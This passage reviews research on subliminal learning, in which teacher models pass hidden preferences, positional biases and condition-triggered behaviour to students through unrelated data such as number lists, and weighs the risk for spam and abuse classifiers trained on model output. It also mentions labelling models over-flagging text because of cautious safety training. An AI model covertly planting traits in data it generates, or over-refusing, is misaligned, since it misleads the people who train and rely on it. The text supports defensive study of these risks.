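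One control tested whether the effect arose only because the teacher used certain numbers more often. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept every number but destroyed their order and their link to the prompts. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so most of the signal was in the sequences. That may not be true of every model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo.

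What students learn depends on the teacher's attitude to a topic as well as on the topic itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher's trait was love of crimson, and in 3% when it was hatred of crimson.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

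A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters and that training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives showing how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by about

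ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. But J must be the same for both models, which generally requires the same starting parameters. The argument also covers only a single small step and does not predict how strongly the trait will appear in the student's answers.

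*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student and teacher need the same starting point, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had some extra outputs unrelated to digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it could then classify digits it had never seen. Starting the student's hidden layers from different values weakened the effect but did not eliminate it, provided there were enough extra outputs. Giving the student a different final layer for the digit categories left its accuracy at chance. In these networks, compatible output layers mattered more than an identical starting point.

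### Replications and limits

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference could also pass through paraphrases. GPT-4.1 nano, told to love a particular animal, reworded 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then compared students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases with students of a teacher that had received no such instruction. The first group's preference was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The differences for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the one for owls was not statistically significant.

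A teacher model's preference for an animal could pass to its students even through sentences attacking that animal. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, its students' preference for dolphins was 18.1 points higher than the control group's. Checking paraphrases for accuracy therefore cannot rule out this kind of transfer.

Other experiments found the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. At one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same general instruction as during training ("You are Qwen..."), but in only 12.9% without that instruction. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. However, Tang and colleagues observed it with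 full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent it.

Tang and colleagues also found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the control students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
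|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually much weaker. In Pythia, the strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

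*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the effect and its weakness between models. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and a student trained on its output acquires a similar shift. Different models represent cats in different directions, so the same data would not have the same effect on them. The explanation also predicts which traits students will acquire. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the direction to the original model's activations did not make it favour the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

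Training data can carry a teacher's trait even when the student seems unaffected. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the behaviour of Llama-3 students hardly changed, but the researchers could still approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction from the training data. The trait may also appear in a different form. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that liked emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their tests, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. With 29 other traits in each test, this would happen even more often by chance, so the concentration of gains among related traits is better evidence of transfer.

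### Which classifiers could be affected

A classifier fine-tuned from the same base model as the generator is most at risk of picking up the generator's traits and errors. For example, a company might use its own language model both to write training messages and as the starting point for its spam filter. None of these experiments measured such a filter's false positive or false negative rates, but some of the traits they studied could affect those rates.

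*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions passes to its student. It did in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. If a filter answers "A" for scam and "B" for harmless, an inherited preference for A would raise both recall and the false positive rate. Swapping the letters could reveal the preference, and changing the threshold could correct it if it shifts all scores by the same amount.

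A trait that appears only under certain conditions would be harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. By analogy, a filter could learn to treat messages that mention a particular company differently, and testing would miss this if no test message named the company.

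Useful abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different fine-tuning setting. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%.

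The effect is less clear when the model only labels human text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a trait can pass through scores alone. The student model wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and training favoured the answers with higher scores. A spam filter trains on fixed messages rather than on answers selected by score, and a label of "scam" or "harmless" carries little information. The risk of subliminal transfer is probably lower there, but measuring it would require experiments on fixed labels.

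The condition does not hold for a BERT classifier trained on another company's output, because BERT has different starting parameters, a different vocabulary and a new output layer. Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments were of this type, so subliminal learning probably does not explain their errors.

A classifier can learn biases that are visible in its training text, whatever its starting parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) passed positive sentiment about subjects such as the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text. Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still contained associations with the subject after filtering. A sentiment classifier could learn those associations from the words themselves.

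### Bias against particular groups

Labelling models differ in how readily they classify a text as abusive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several data sets and prompts. The study attributed the errors of Flan-T5 and OPT-IML to training data with mostly negative labels, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat to safety training that encouraged caution.

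Generators can also leave gaps in the text they write. Kath and colleagues describe a 2024 study that prompted several leading models to write biased and bullying messages about different demographic groups. The models tended not to write some categories of harmful message, and the sentiment of their messages was skewed. A classifier trained on these messages could miss abuse aimed at groups that the generator left out.

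These findings describe the labelling models and generators, not a trained classifier's error rates for each group. The closest evidence comes from Horych and colleagues, who swapped group names and found that the classifier trained on machine labels changed its answer more often than the one trained on human labels. Their test does not show which groups receive more false alarms or how much of the difference came from the labels.

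When a labelling model mislabels harmless messages as hateful, a classifier trained on its labels will flag messages at a lower true chance of being hateful, and this effect can be larger for some groups than for others. Suppose the labelling model catches all hateful messages but also labels as hateful 30% of harmless messages that mention one religious group and 5% of other harmless messages. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly and uses a threshold of 0.5 will flag messages about the group when their true chance of being hateful is above 29%, but other messages only when it is above 47%.

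The overall false positive rate can hide this difference. If 3% of harmless messages mention the group, and the classifier flags 20% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is only 2.5%. The team must calculate the rate separately for each group to see the problem. If a group's actual false positive rate is 10%, an estimate from 200 harmless messages about that group has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

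Generating equal numbers of hateful and harmless messages about each group can prevent a group's name from predicting the label. Kath and colleagues describe a 2022 data set of 274,000 generated statements that was balanced in this way. They report that training on it substantially improved detection of implicit toxicity. People still had to correct some labels, and equal numbers do not ensure that the messages about each group are equally realistic.

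### When the same model supplies the test labels

If a model labels both the training and the test messages, its mistakes count as correct answers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are scams, and the labelling model finds 400 of them but also labels 190 harmless messages as scams. One classifier copies these labels perfectly. A second, more accurate classifier finds the same 400 scams plus 50 more and repeats only 95 of the 190 false alarms.

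| Classifier | True recall | True precision | Recall on model labels | Precision on model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labelling model | 80% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Better classifier | 90% | 83% | 84% | 91% |

The test ranks the worse classifier first because it penalises the better one for finding the 50 scams that the labelling model missed and for avoiding 95 of that model's false alarms.

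Using another model for the test labels helps only if the two models make different mistakes. For a task with two categories,

measured accuracy = 1 − c − t + 2s,

where c is the classifier's true error rate, t is the share of wrong test labels, and s is the share of messages on which both are wrong. If c and t are both 10% and the mistakes are independent, measured accuracy is 82%, which is too low. If the mistakes are identical, it is 100%. The test overstates the classifier's accuracy whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the mistakes in the test labels.

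Agreement between related models is therefore limited evidence that a label is right. Mitra and colleagues kept only labels on which two OpenAI models agreed, but experts disagreed with about a tenth of those they checked.

Tests of models that write free-form answers have a similar problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) uses that term for the inflated scores a judge model gives a student when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. Researchers can detect this by comparing the judge's scores with those of an equally capable but unrelated judge. In classification, the inflation would come from shared wrong labels rather than from a judge's preference for certain answers. The paper does not establish how large that effect is for classifiers, and a team would need human-checked labels to measure it.

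### Labels sold as human work

Buying labels from people may not solve the problem, because paid workers can use language models too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions.

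Newer figures vary greatly by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Its detection methods flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, so the true Prolific rate could plausibly be between 3% and 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts.

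All these figures concern writing or surveys, so the rate for labelling could differ. Copied labels are harder to detect, because a worker who only chooses between "scam" and "harmless" writes no text to examine.

Even partial use of models by workers can undermine the usual practice of taking a majority vote. If three workers each make independent mistakes on 10% of messages, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if two of them copy the same model, the majority is wrong whenever the model is. If 34% of workers copied the model, its answer would become the label for about 27% of messages.

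A team can check whether workers are copying a model's answers by including messages with known labels that popular models get wrong. Workers who repeatedly give the same wrong answers as one model are probably using it. It is safer to have trained staff label the test set under supervision, because the team relies on it to notice any other problem.
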